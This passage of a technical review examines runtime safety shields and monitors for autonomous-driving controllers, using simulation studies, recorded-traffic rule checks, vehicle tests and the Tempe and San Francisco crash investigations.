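The ego car still crashed when it made an emergency stop instead of following the second network in 181 of that network's crashes in default traffic and 40 of its crashes with a braking front car. The theorem rules out such crashes, but it describes continuous motion, while the simulator moves the cars in small steps and treats each car's speed as constant during a step.

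A car braking from 30 m/s at 5 m/s² needs exactly 90 metres to stop. If a simulator calculates the distance travelled in each step from the speed at the start of that step, it gives a stopping distance of 91.5 metres with ten steps a second and 90.15 metres with a hundred. A car that starts braking 91 metres from a stopped vehicle therefore crashes in the coarser simulation but stops in time in the finer one.

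Prebet and colleagues found that the crashes under emergency braking disappeared with finer steps. In almost all of these cases, the network's own action still led to a crash.

When a model and a simulator disagree, either could be wrong. Prebet and colleagues trusted their model because the written specification supported it, but they note that a specification may not always exist. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of the RSS rules, locates faults by checking whether an alarm came before the crash. In one simulation, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one time step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that moment, when the correct response would still have prevented the crash. If a car crashes without an earlier alarm, the study attributes the crash to the formal model. Coarse time steps could also cause a crash without an alarm, so it makes sense to rerun the drive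 with finer steps before changing the model.

A model can also be wrong about how other drivers react. *Interaction-Aware Predictive Environmental Control Barrier Function for Emergency Lane Change* (2026) tested a controller in highway-env that predicts how a neighbouring car will respond to its manoeuvre. It assumed a more cooperative driver than the simulated one. The ego car still changed lanes safely, but the neighbouring car moved slightly sideways. A version that allowed for several kinds of driver avoided this sideways movement. The demonstration covers only one manoeuvre, so it shows little about how large an error the controller could tolerate.

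### A car missing from the observation

The one crash under Bombarda and colleagues' enforcer happened because the observation includes only the four vehicles closest to the ego car, whatever their lane. If four vehicles in other lanes are closer than the one in the ego car's own lane, the observation omits that vehicle and the enforcer leaves the agent in control. In the run that crashed, the car ahead appeared in the observation only when the ego car overtook a vehicle in another lane.

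A long control cycle makes such a late appearance more dangerous. Suppose the ego car is travelling at 30 m/s when another car, travelling at 20 m/s, appears 18 metres ahead just after a decision. With a one-second cycle, the gap shrinks to 8 metres before the enforcer can act. Braking at 5 m/s² to match the other car's speed uses up another 10 metres of the gap, so the ego car crashes. With a half-second cycle, 13 metres remain when the enforcer acts, so the ego car stays 3 metres clear.

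This fits the researchers' finding of no crashes in 100 runs at two decisions a second. But if the true crash rate had stayed at one in 50, there would still be a 13% chance of no crashes in 100 runs. Faster decisions also don't reveal the missing car any earlier relative to the traffic. A more direct remedy would be to treat a full list as incomplete. When all four listed vehicles are in other lanes, the shield could assume another car is in the AI driver's lane, just beyond the farthest of them.

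### Allowing for measurement error and delay

A shield can allow for sensor error by considering a range of possible states instead of a single estimate. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of estimates containing the true state with a chosen probability. The shield restricts the available actions based on this set. If the estimates of a car's gap to the vehicle ahead ranged from 60 to 70 metres, the cautious choice would be to apply the distance rule as if the gap were 60.

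The chosen probability applies to each observation separately, so it is a poor guide to a whole drive. At 95%, and with independent errors, there is only a 13% chance that every set in a 40-observation drive contains the true state, though a miss doesn't necessarily cause a crash.

Scarbro and colleagues' case study involves guiding aircraft along taxiways. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses a similar task. Even with a strict safety threshold, its main shield failed in about a third of runs under one type of perception error and just over a quarter under another. A single noisy observation often fit several positions that required different steering corrections. A car that is unsure of the distance ahead can usually brake, but no steering correction is right both for a vehicle left of the centre line and for one right of it.

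Greater caution can also leave the system unable to act. In an obstacle-avoidance task from the same paper, a shield that used only the latest observation failed in 1% of runs but got stuck in 99%. Using earlier observations and actions as well helped, because they rule out many of the possible positions.

Delays cause errors that grow with speed. At 30 metres per second, a measurement that is half a second old places a stopped vehicle 15 metres too far away. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) describes a shield that starts from the last known state, applies the actions taken since, and works out every state the car could now be in. If the controller's action is unsafe, the shield picks the correction with the best average safety score over those states. The researchers tested it in CARLA on a driver they had made more reckless, and they deliberately underestimated braking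 power in their model to leave a margin for error.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that covers this type of shield, defines one such score, *controllability*, as the longest delay under which a state would still be safe. In another thesis, *Safety of Self-driving Cars*, the shield accounts for the time a lane-keeping network takes to compute its output by predicting the car's motion and checking the safety rules over the whole delay.

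*Dual Stress* (2026) tests a navigation monitor under sensor delays of 50 and 100 milliseconds, noise, lost measurements and a combination of these faults. The researchers chose the conditions in advance and kept the alarm thresholds fixed, so they couldn't tune the monitor to each fault. In a separate test, they repeated 85 scenarios with full braking from the moment of the alarm, which prevented 82 collisions. They have not yet compared this with braking at moments without an alarm, so the test doesn't show how much the alarm's timing contributed.

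### A safer controller in a less safe car

A monitor that treats the controller as a black box still works when engineers install a better controller, but it may not work as well. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) trained a neural network to drive in CARLA and saved it at five stages. Their monitor used a simulated laser scanner, separate from the controller's sensors, and triggered emergency braking when an obstacle was too close.

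Each of the five controllers drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations. Each drive ended at the destination or with a crash. The researchers then replayed the recorded actions and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. If the monitor could have braked throughout, an early false alarm could have changed the rest of the drive, and the original crash might not have occurred. The monitor's *coverage* is the share of the controller's crashes that the monitor prevents.

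The table compares the second and fifth controllers, which were the safest of the five when driving alone. Crash rates are per kilometre.

| Traffic | Second: alone | Second: coverage | Second: with monitor | Fifth: alone | Fifth: coverage | Fifth: with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 73% | 0.130 | 0.32 | 54% | 0.147 |
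| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 | 74% | 0.192 | 0.55 | 60% | 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles, the fifth controller crashed 26% less often than the second when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both did. Over 100 kilometres, the second controller would cause 69 crashes without the monitor, which would prevent about 52 of them and leave 17. The fifth would cause 51, of which the monitor would prevent about 31 and leave 20.

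Terrosi and colleagues explain that the controller learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to help, so the remaining crashes were harder to prevent. That explains the lower coverage but would not by itself make the car less safe. The number of remaining crashes rose from 17 to 20, so the fifth controller must also have caused more crashes that the monitor can't prevent.

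The change matters for anyone who tests the controller and the monitor separately. Averaged over the four traffic levels, the fifth controller with the monitor had 0.174 crashes per kilometre. Combining the fifth controller's own crash rate with the monitor's coverage on the second controller would have given a prediction of 0.107, which is 39% too low.

With at most 600 drives per traffic level, chance could explain the higher crash rate at any one level, though the rate was higher at all four. The drop in coverage is much stronger evidence. The controllers were very poor drivers and all came from one training process, so Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen and don't estimate how common it is. The design guaranteed that every controller was safer with the monitor than without it, because a monitor that brakes only just before a crash can't cause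 one through a false alarm.

No later study appears to have repeated the test directly. In Vu's highway-env results, which allow an indirect comparison, the shield reduced crashes by 85% with the default controller and by 88% with the safer one, so the effect does not always occur. A shield with a sound invariant avoids the effect altogether as long as its assumptions hold, because the shield then prevents every collision, whichever controller proposes the actions.

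For other monitors, Terrosi and colleagues recommend retesting the whole vehicle whenever the controller changes. They also warn that a controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but which trigger risky emergency braking. Something similar may have happened in Li and colleagues' LMDrive tests, where better instructions led to sharper evasive manoeuvres and the software around the monitor limited the steering.

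### False alarms and needless braking

*Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, by Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, examines false alarms that arise because a monitor is simpler than the system it checks. In their design, the planner and the monitor each calculate the free space around the car, and the monitor rejects any path that leaves the free space it calculated. The monitor maps the surroundings less precisely than the planner. If the planner leaves a metre between the car and an obstacle, but the monitor's outline of the obstacle extends 1.2 metres too far, the monitor rejects a safe path. If the car then brakes suddenly, the car behind may hit it.

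The proposed solution is to send the monitor's free space to the planner, which then uses only the area that both classify as free. In the example, the planner would move the path at least 20 centimetres further out, and the monitor would accept it. A faulty monitor can't make the planner use unsafe space, because its input can only remove space from the planner's area. It could still leave the planner with an unnecessarily awkward path or none at all.

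Mehmed and colleagues proved that this removes false alarms in an abstract model where the planner, the monitor's perception and the final check fail independently and at most one fails at a time. The model doesn't describe actual sensors or paths, and the proof doesn't cover unsafe paths that the monitor wrongly accepts.

Noise also causes false alarms, and a common remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes an emergency-brake monitor that receives ten laser scans a second. When it has a reliable estimate of an object's motion, it brakes only after three urgent scans in a row. If 1% of scans wrongly looked urgent, a monitor that reacted to each one would brake 360 times an hour. Waiting for three in a row would reduce this to about once in 28 hours if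 the errors were independent. Real errors, such as a persistent reflection, may last for several scans, so the improvement could be much smaller.

In *LSRE* (2025), a temporal filter reduced a learned risk detector's false alarms from 8.29% to 0.98% of frames in 30 minutes of ordinary CARLA driving, or from about two and a half minutes to 18 seconds. If the car braked at each remaining false alarm, it could still make several needless stops.

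Waiting for confirmation can also cause a crash. In a simulated encounter from *AutoAgent0*, a monitor that measured the driving model's uncertainty needed three consecutive warnings before it could intervene. Fewer than three came in a row, and the car hit a pedestrian. Pan and colleagues reduce this risk by having their monitor brake after one scan if an object that has just appeared is very close and blocks enough of the path.

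A monitor can raise false alarms because it checks the wrong area. On a bend, a simple region can include kerbs and parked cars beside the road but miss the space that the car's outer corner will pass through. In simulation, Pan and colleagues placed a cylinder at the outer edge of the car's path and varied the speed and the tightness of the turn. With a parallelogram-shaped region, the monitor always detected the cylinder, but too late to prevent a collision in 36.1% of trials. With a strip that followed only the rear corners, it missed the cylinder in 57.7% of trials. With a region that followed all four corners, it detected the cylinder every time and prevented every collision.

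Even a correct and timely alarm doesn't help if the car doesn't act on it. In another encounter in *AutoAgent0*, an RSS monitor issued a braking request, but the request competed with the planner's proposal, which had a higher score. The car braked later and still crashed.

### Monitoring the assumptions

A program can also monitor whether a shield's assumptions hold. The pre-shield of Prebet and colleagues normally includes such a check, but they had to relax it because the full check would have switched the shield off in most highway-env states. For example, if the model assumes that cars brake at no more than 5 m/s², a car that slows from 30 to 24 m/s in one second fails the full check.

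The shield prevented every crash in their experiments with the relaxed check, so the full check would probably have disabled the shield in many situations where it was useful. A departure from the model removes the guarantee, but braking when the gap is too short may still be sensible. Wang and Althoff's reachability shield is more selective, adjusting or dropping an assumption only for the vehicle that has broken it.

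A check must also handle missing data. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends classifying each assumption as established, violated or unknown, and using "unknown" when evidence is missing or outdated. The Asmeta enforcer instead treated a car's absence from a limited list as evidence that the lane was clear.

The same paper points out that periodic checks can't protect against an assumption that fails arbitrarily fast before an irreversible action. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) gives examples from robotics. Its monitor raises an alarm, which stops the robot, when it has enough evidence that a learned safety condition no longer holds. Without the monitor, the robot left its safe region in 83 of 180 runs with faults. The monitor raised no alarms in fault-free runs, but in some tasks the arm left the safe region within 35 to 39 steps,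 before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

Slower changes can also leave too little time to respond. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, 31 metres apart, and the shield assumes that both can brake at 5 m/s². It then detects that the ego car can manage only 3 m/s², perhaps because its brakes have overheated. The ego car now needs a gap of more than 60 metres even if it brakes at once, so the shield cannot immediately restore its safety guarantee. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers specify a response and a deadline for every assumption they monitor. It also suggests watching for gradual signs of trouble, such as a safety filter intervening more and more often.

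The check on the assumptions can also fail, especially if it relies on the same sensors as the shield. If a sensor misses a stopped vehicle, a dangerous action could look safe and the fallback could look available, with no sign that anything is wrong. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, therefore recommends testing safeguards together as well as separately.

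## Evidence from recorded traffic and real cars

Researchers can also test a rule without a simulator, by checking recordings of real traffic against it. Such a test can measure how often people break the rule, and therefore how often a shield that enforced it literally would interrupt ordinary driving. It can't measure how many crashes a shield would prevent, because the recorded cars had no monitor.

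### How often drivers break formal rules

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues tested German motorway rules on more than 2,500 vehicles. Most of the data came from highD, a collection of drone recordings that show each vehicle for several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that never broke it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Obey the speed limits | 77.9% |
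| Don't brake hard without a reason | 94.9% |
| Don't pass on the right | 99.2% |
| Don't obstruct the traffic flow | 99.8% |
| All tested rules together | 36.6% |

Three further rules, on stopping, turning round and leaving a lane for emergency vehicles, had no violations because the situations they cover never arose.

At most 2% of vehicles broke more than one rule, since the shares that broke each rule add up to 65.3% and 63.4% broke at least one. A monitor that enforced the whole set would therefore interfere with many more drivers than a monitor for any single rule. The test is also strict, because exceeding the speed limit by 1 km/h for a moment counts as a violation.

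The safe distance in this test was short because Maierhofer and colleagues assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 10 m/s² for the rear car and 10.5 m/s² for the front car. When both cars travel at 30 m/s, the required gap is about 11 metres, compared with 65 metres in the earlier RSS example. The gap grows quickly when the rear car is faster. A car at 35 m/s behind one at 25 m/s needs 42 metres, so some of the violations may come from drivers who closed in on a slower vehicle before changing lanes.

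Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, measured the share of time that drivers were too close to the vehicle in front, instead of the share of vehicles that were. With an assumed reaction time of one second, it was about 8% at a merging site in Germany and about 4% at one in China. These figures could describe the same kind of traffic as the 37% of vehicles in the highD test. If 37 out of 100 vehicles were too close for two of the ten seconds in which a drone filmed them, the rule would be broken 7.4% of the time.

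A third analysis, *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022), used 14.3 million data points to score how far drivers departed from the distance rule. Just over half of the drivers kept to it strictly, and most of the others deviated only slightly. A shield that applies a hard threshold would treat those small deviations the same as dangerous tailgating.

Recordings can also show that a rule is badly written. Esterle and colleagues found mistakes in their own definitions this way, and they suggest that a rule nearly everyone breaks is probably wrong. For example, *No driver, No Regulation?* (2022) checked recorded traffic against Chinese traffic law. The monitor required cars to cross a junction along a circular arc, with no tolerance, and so recorded many violations. The researchers concluded that the arc needed changing.

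### What literal enforcement would do

Chinese law requires motorway drivers to stay at least 100 metres behind the car ahead at speeds above 100 km/h, and at least 50 metres behind at lower speeds. It also sets a minimum speed for each lane. In the recordings of congested traffic used for *No driver, No Regulation?*, drivers often broke both rules. One car followed another at 70 km/h with a gap of 8 metres, and another drove at 58 km/h in a lane with a minimum of 110 km/h.

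A shield could not enforce both rules in such traffic. For a car doing 70 km/h in that fast lane, 8 metres behind the next vehicle, the distance rule requires it to slow down and the minimum-speed rule requires it to speed up. If the shield prioritised distance, the car would drop back until the gap reached 50 metres, and other drivers would probably move into the space and make it brake again. The researchers propose a further module that cancels violations of non-mandatory rules when the traffic makes them unavoidable, but someone would have to decide which rules it may cancel.

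They also used the recordings to set numbers that the law doesn't specify. For example, they allow a car to straddle a lane line for up to six seconds, because 99.92% of the recorded lane changes took less time than that. Ordinary drivers can follow a rule set this way, but a low violation count is then partly a result of the method. The method also makes common habits the standard, whether or not they are safe.

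An overcautious shield can break one rule while enforcing another. Under the braking rule of Maierhofer and colleagues, a car that has a safe gap may not brake more than 2 m/s² harder than the vehicle in front. Suppose two cars are 40 metres apart, both travelling at 30 metres per second. A shield that requires the 65-metre RSS gap would brake the rear car at up to 5 m/s², although 40 metres is more than three times the gap that Maierhofer and colleagues require. By their definition, this is unnecessary braking, a violation that only about one in twenty of the recorded drivers committed.

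Whether a rule fits city traffic depends on its form. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (2024) reports median speeds of about 6 to 7 metres per second in four driving datasets, with median gaps of 18 to 30 metres. The median time to collision (TTC) is 6 or 7 seconds, far above a two-second TTC limit. For two cars at 7 metres per second, the RSS formula with a one-second reaction time and acceleration and braking limits of 5 m/s² requires 19 metres, close to the median gap in two of the datasets. A shield with this rule could intervene very often. Prebet and colleagues proved a condition that takes the proposed action into account, and for the same two cars it would allow "idle" at any gap above 7 metres. These medians don't give an intervention rate, because they don't show which gaps occurred at which speeds.

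Maierhofer and colleagues expect automated cars to be able to obey the rules without disturbing traffic, because these cars react faster than people. Faster reactions could plausibly make this true for following distances, but they don't help with speed limits that a fifth of the surrounding drivers ignore.

### Other drivers and the assumptions in the proofs

Recorded violations matter even when a shield keeps the ego car within every rule, because another driver who cuts in can put the ego car outside the shield's invariant. In the recordings Esterle and colleagues used, roughly one in four lane changes in both countries left too little room for the vehicle behind.

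The formal rule of Maierhofer and colleagues allows for this by giving the following car three seconds after a cut-in to restore the gap before the monitor counts a violation. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but the car is still at risk during those three seconds, so a shield needs to start restoring the gap at once.

The figure of one lane change in four comes from two merging areas, in a dataset that focuses on places where vehicles interact closely, so it is not a general rate. It is mainly a reason for designers to include frequent cut-ins in simulator tests.

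### A safety layer on a full-size van

In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) moved two controllers from the CARLA simulator to an electric Ford van without further training on real roads. Both controllers had learned to drive through reinforcement learning, with a vision-language model helping to assign the rewards. The van's software turned images from one front camera into a map of the nearby road, similar to the one the controllers had used in simulation. The controllers then chose a speed and a path curvature 20 times a second.

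A safety layer checked each command before the van carried it out. It capped the speed at 15 km/h, limited how quickly the steering could change, and allowed the van to stray at most 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane. It triggered emergency braking if the controller's output was invalid, if the camera or the vehicle's data connection failed, if the van left a permitted area, or if someone pressed the stop button. The published pseudocode also includes braking for an obstacle within a set radius, which the text does not mention.

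Each controller made 20 attempts at each of three tasks, all on one day in December 2025 on two roads in Madison, Wisconsin. A trained safety driver sat ready to take over.

| Task | Completed by DriveVLM-RL | Completed by VLM-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Follow another car | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Get past a stationary obstacle | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Stop at a stop sign, with a pedestrian nearby | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

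At the stop sign, the safety driver had to intervene in 4 runs with the first controller and 16 with the second. Both controllers had the same safety layer, which contained no rule about stop signs or giving way, so the safety driver had to do the job of a traffic-law monitor.

Huang and colleagues designed the experiment to test the transfer from simulation, so it provides little evidence about the layer itself. They counted how often the driver took over, but not how often the layer changed a command, and they made no runs without the layer. The speed cap may have been the most effective rule. At 15 km/h, a van that brakes at 5 m/s² stops in under 2 metres, so a late decision by the controller or the driver does much less harm than at motorway speed.

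The camera would also have been a weak basis for a distance rule. In a comparison of 200 simulated images, the reconstructed map marked most of the road ahead correctly, but its vehicles hardly overlapped with their true positions. According to the pseudocode, the lane check used this same map, so a mistake in it could cause errors in both the controller and the safety layer. The van carried three laser scanners and a radar, but the controllers didn't use them.

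Both controllers did better on the road than in CARLA, where the first completed 27% of its routes after the same conversion and the second completed 20%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the much simpler tasks on the road, so the difference doesn't mean that the simulation results were too low.

### A rule filter on a model car

In *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, Zhang, Badakis and colleagues (2025) tested a filter with explicit traffic rules on a one-tenth-scale car. The car drove around a 7 by 3 metre laboratory floor, which represented a neighbourhood ten times as long and wide. A motion-capture system measured the car's position, while a simulator supplied the pedestrians, traffic lights and sensor readings. The test included real motors, tyres and network delays, but not the errors of real cameras or laser scanners.

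The filter acts on the distance to a pedestrian or red light, measured in the simulator's full-size units. Above 15 metres, it passes on the controller's speed command. Between 10 and 15 metres, it slows the car, and at 10 metres or less, it commands a stop. In the demonstrations, the car stopped for a pedestrian and kept its distance from a virtual car in front. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many runs they made or how often the filter failed, so the demonstrations are evidence that it can work on hardware but don't show how reliably it does so.

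The fixed distances have the same weakness as those in the ProB shield. A full-size car braking at 5 m/s² needs exactly 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, but 22.5 metres from 15 metres per second. At the higher speed, it would already be too close to stop in time when the filter first reacted.

Zhang and colleagues also wrote the rules in temporal logic and had a program generate the filter. The method ensures that the car changes correctly between driving, slowing and stopping when it receives the labels "warning" and "urgent". It does not check the distances that define those labels. The paper swaps the distances for "warning" and "no danger" by mistake in its definition, but its simulation uses the intended ones.

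### Tempe, 2018: a delay to avoid false alarms

Crash investigations cover real traffic at normal speeds, but each describes a single sequence of events. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

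The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before the collision. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard, to avoid needless hard stops after false alarms. It would then brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision entirely. Uber had also removed a separate check by disabling the car maker's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

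In a simplified example, a car travelling at 19 m/s is 22 metres from a pedestrian and can brake at 7 m/s². It hits the pedestrian at about 7 m/s if it brakes at once, but at about 18 m/s if it waits a second, because it then has only 3 metres left to brake. A rule that allows braking only when it can prevent the crash would lose this reduction in impact speed.

The case doesn't show how long a monitor should wait for confirmation, because that also depends on how many dangerous false stops the delay prevented. The delay was one cause of the crash, but the investigators mainly blamed the safety operator, who had been looking at her phone, and also criticised Uber's safety management. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) argues more broadly that such failures can arise from perception, prediction, control and monitoring assumptions, not just from one faulty model.

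### San Francisco, 2023: the wrong fallback

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. According to the review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the taxi's software mistook the frontal collision for a side impact. The taxi was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so it moved off again and dragged her about 6 metres.

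Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor collision, because a car that stays in its lane may be hit by another car. It was the wrong action here because the software had misjudged what had happened. A monitor that checked only for free space at the roadside could have approved the manoeuvre. To prevent it, the monitor would also have had to keep the car still unless it could confirm that nobody was underneath. Cruise later changed the software so that its cars would stay still after a crash like this one.

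One crash can't show how often pulling over prevents a second collision, or how often a car that stays put causes one. Choosing between the two fallbacks would require data on many minor collisions, including those in which pulling over worked as intended.
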